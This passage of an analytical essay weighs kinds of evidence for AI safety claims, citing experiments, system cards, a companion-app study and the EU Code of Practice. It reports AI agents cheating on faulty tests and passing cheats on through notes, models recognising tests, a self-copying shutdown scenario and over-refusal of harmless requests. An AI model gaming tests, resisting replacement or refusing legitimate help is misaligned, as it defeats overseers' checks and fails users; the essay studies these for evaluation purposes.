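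Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view, compared with 7% alone, seems to come from one sentence in its instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a team with an empty file and without the sentence. This gives cold testing some support, since the lone agents had no earlier history and still cheated often, and its defenders could propose adding the sentence and the file to the test. But the evaluator would then have to decide which sentences and files an agent is likely to meet, which amounts to testing under realistic conditions.

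More charitably, when a label marked a cheat as accepted, the agents may have reasonably inferred that the people in charge would tolerate it, as a new employee might. The labels did matter, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line to the file stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But this reading can't explain why 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Some of the effect probably comes from learning how to cheat. Among lone agents, seeing a working cheat with no name or label raised the cheating rate from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

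Testing a fresh copy after an incident might not reveal the problem either. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty file after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it could see an accepted cheat. So cheating doesn't inevitably spread, and evaluators can identify the models that resist it by showing them an accepted cheat.

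Vaid's results are strong evidence that these models can be led to cheat and of how they respond to a particular kind of context, but much weaker evidence of how often they cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another. It is still unknown how often a first cheat appears in the systems that companies run.

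### The case for realistic conversations

People mostly want safety claims to help them decide whether to release or use a model, which requires knowing how much harm will follow. The harm occurs in the conversations and tasks that people bring to the model. Both Anthropic and Vaid found that behavior there can be very different from behavior in a fresh context. If these premises hold, a claim about harm should rest on conversations like the real ones, with each kind weighted by how common it is.

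This is average behavior again, with failures as the behavior of interest. If qₛ is the share of use that consists of conversations of kind s, and fₛ is the model's failure rate in them, the overall frequency of failure is

$$F = \sum_s q_s f_s$$

Companies often publish something close to one of these numbers but not the other. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. We can't validly estimate F by multiplying 0.01% by the remaining 8%, which would give one bad reply in 125,000 messages, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI warns in an addendum to GPT-5's system card (the developer's published report on a model's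 testing and safety) that such error rates don't represent average traffic. The failure rate in typical conversations of this kind is probably lower than 8%. But OpenAI must fail to detect some messages with these signs, so the true share is probably higher than 0.01%. A sound estimate would require grading a random sample of real conversations.

A small percentage of users can still be a lot of people. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thoughts or plans, which The Decoder calculates as 1.2 million out of 800 million people. If 1% of those 1.2 million received one harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people every week.

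Frequency claims can become outdated because the way people use models changes. A mix of conversations sampled in 2025 would have contained few of the large agent teams that became common in 2026. Reporting each fₛ separately lets others combine the rates with their own qₛ, but only for the kinds of conversation that have been tested.

Another difficulty is that real conversations with a new model exist only after its release, when any harm has already begun. A developer can get an earlier estimate by running the new model on tasks that people gave to an older one or on tasks from the developer's own staff. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI did something like this with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol and made no attempts to get around an automatic safeguard. If that zero covers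 all 54,000 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such attempts is about 1 in 18,000. The bound applies to tasks like those of OpenAI's staff, who may use the model quite differently from the public.

Simulated users and the users in Anthropic's multi-turn tests may also not resemble real users. If a simulation has the wrong mix of conversations, its results can be precise but not apply to the conversations people actually have.

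### The case for the worst behavior found

An average over realistic conversations can miss the failures that cause the most harm. Suppose a model has a minor failure, causing 1 unit of harm, in one of every 1,000 conversations, and a disaster, causing 1 million units, in one of every 100 million. The expected harm per conversation is 0.001 units from minor failures and 0.01 from disasters. Disasters account for ten times as much harm, but an evaluator would need about 100 million conversations to expect to see one.

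The argument for resting claims on the worst behavior starts from cases like this:

1. A few failures of some kinds would do more damage than all the ordinary ones combined.
2. If a very large number of people use a model, even very unlikely conversations will happen, and a person who wants a harmful result can keep trying.
3. Random samples of realistic conversations are too small to find such failures.
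4. For harms of this kind, a safety claim should therefore rest on the worst behavior that a deliberate search can find.

Searches of this sort find failures. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner. They had another model play nine users with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. The simulated users first exchanged neutral messages with Replika about family, work and hobbies, so that it wouldn't respond as it does to a new account. They then went through scenarios with it involving risks such as self-harm, substance use or violent fantasies, for up to 15 turns each.

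Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, usually because they mirrored or normalized something dangerous. In the scenario about users who try to compensate for eating, the share was 62.5%, though that figure probably comes from only one or two conversations, since each was short. A vulnerable user could therefore get a series of harmful replies without using any tricks. These results can't be used to estimate how often this happens to Replika's users, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out these risks.

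The standard covers only severe harm in ordinary conversations. This answers the possible objection that every model will do something alarming in some context, so no model could meet the standard. For example, any model that follows instructions will write "I would resist shutdown" if a user asks it to repeat the sentence, but repeating it harms nobody. The standard also excludes elaborate attacks, though an evaluator worried about criminals would want to include those and make a separate claim about them.

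A harder problem is that the worst behavior found depends on how thoroughly someone searches. A team that tries 100,000 conversations will usually find something worse than a team that tries ten. Two models' worst results are therefore comparable only if the searches were equally thorough, and a search that finds nothing supports a claim only about searches of that size. Reports should give the number of conversations tried as well as the worst one, so that readers can tell whether a failure took ten conversations to find or 100,000.

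Preparing only for the worst case can also hurt users. A company could eliminate harmful replies about suicide by having its model refuse to discuss the subject, but this would fail many people who need help. Anthropic therefore also measured refusals of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of these requests, so its high score on risky messages didn't come from refusing everything.

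The choice between these kinds of evidence should depend mostly on the harm. When one occurrence would be a catastrophe, such as help with a biological weapon, a safety claim should rest on the worst behavior found in a thorough search, even if the average rate of harmful replies is low. For harms that build up over many conversations, such as flattery or slightly bad advice, frequency matters more than a single terrible transcript. Claims about self-harm need both kinds of evidence, since one bad reply can contribute to a death and more than a million people a week may be at risk. Cold tests are useful for comparing models and predicting their first replies, but they aren't enough on their own to support claims about worst-case behavior or about frequency across conversations.

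### How far a broad claim can reach

Developers and researchers often want to make a more general claim, such as that a model is safe or ethical. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such claims go well beyond the evidence. Their main targets are tests that describe a situation in a short text and ask the model what it would do, often with a fixed list of options. They count the utility experiments of Mazeika and colleagues among them. To get from these answers to a claim about safety, one has to make two assumptions:

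- Scaffold-generalization: the answers also predict what the model does when software connects it to tools, files and memory, which turns it into an agent.
- Situation-generalization: behavior in some real situations predicts behavior in the other relevant ones.

Most of the paper is about the first assumption, and one of its examples resembles the shutdown question. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, that it could secretly copy itself, and that it must now decide whether to do so. In the realistic version, an agent receives a large amount of office material, including chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email announcing the new model. The agent isn't told that it has a decision to make. The inputs are so different that the model's answer to the questionnaire is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent,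 and vice versa. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents, though they describe the evidence so far as preliminary.

Their case against the second assumption applies to conversations as well as agents. A claim that a model is safe covers the many situations in which it might realistically be deployed and could do harm. A few tests can't support that claim the way a few test drives can for a car, because a language model's behavior is too complex for anyone to assume it will stay much the same in other situations. A few serious deviations can also be enough to make the claim false. Justifying it would therefore take extensive evidence from a wide variety of situations, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that the evidence available today falls well short.

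This conclusion seems right for unrestricted claims but too strong for some narrower ones. A polling firm can estimate how people will vote even if they differ widely, because it samples them at random. Similarly, if 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from one product contained no failures, that would put the product's failure rate below about 0.1%, however complicated the model is. But the estimate would hold only while people used the product in the same way, and it would not rule out rarer failures. It would therefore support a claim about how often one product fails over one period, but not the claim that the model is safe.

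Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for specific, narrow risks that arise only in chat. For agents, they want tests in realistic environments with real opportunities to misbehave. They also propose checking whether a test works by training a model to have the bad tendency and seeing whether the test detects it.

The same check would be useful for drift. A researcher could train a model to accept shutdown in fresh chats but resist it after twenty turns of conversation about its own survival, then run a standard set of single questions on it. The model would pass, so a set like this can't support a claim about long conversations, however many questions it contains.

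### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code sets out one way to meet them. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety chapter covers propensities as well as capabilities (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The propensities it lists include a model's tendency to deceive or manipulate, harmful resistance to having its goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems.

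However, the code gives propensities less weight than capabilities. Companies must evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are things like access to tools. They must also define the risk levels that determine whether a model is acceptable, which have to refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. A company could therefore follow the code with risk levels based only on what its model can do, and use what the model tends to do as supporting evidence.

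Several of the code's requirements correspond to one of the four kinds of claim:

- Tests have to match the way people are expected to use the model, including the software and tools around it. This supports frequency claims.
- Tests also have to minimize the risk of under-elicitation, which means failing to bring out the full range of what a model can do or is inclined to do. This is closer to a search for the worst behavior.
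- After release, companies have to keep gathering information about the model, for example through user feedback, incident reports and outside researchers. Only monitoring of this kind can show whether the expected use was the actual use.

These requirements don't specify how long a company's test conversations should be. The code mentions multi-turn interactions, but as a way a model might manipulate people. It defines external validity as how well results represent behavior outside the test, and it suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. A company that expects long conversations would therefore struggle to justify tests with single messages. The code also suggests rerunning evaluations under different conditions as one way to show that results are accurate within the test. Both suggestions leave the company a lot of discretion.

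For each relevant evaluation, companies must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, along with any transcripts that particularly influenced their view of a risk. Five samples can't establish a rate, but they make it harder to select an unusual result and present it as typical. Companies must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for calling a risk acceptable would no longer hold. A developer that took this requirement seriously and had tested only short conversations would have to list long ones among those conditions.

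### What developers report about long conversations

Recent system cards list results for single messages and longer conversations separately, and a model that does worse on one doesn't always do worse on the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. It reports that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to single requests and performed in line with Opus 4.8 in longer conversations, although its answers in those conversations were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should be to reduce harm. Anthropic also added a multi-turn test on elections, in which Opus 5 failed less often than its predecessor.

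OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and from people trying to provoke failures. It also reports improvement in serious cases where the wider context, rather than an explicit request, makes the danger clear. Conversation history can therefore also make a model safer, because it may reveal an intention that a single message hides. ChatGPT can use short safety summaries to recognize signs of harmful intent that build up within a conversation or across several. These summaries are another reason an evaluator's new chat in the app may not be a cold condition.

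OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and expanded its alignment section six days later to explain that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also advised readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the evidence that the model can recognize tests, and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI is making essentially the situation-generalization argument about its own model.

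A system card can also mix claims about a model with claims about a product. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. It reports that changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with this, but the weights stayed the same, so the models still have the tendency. A business that builds its own chatbot on either model doesn't automatically get that system prompt, so Anthropic's results for claude.ai may not hold for the business's users.
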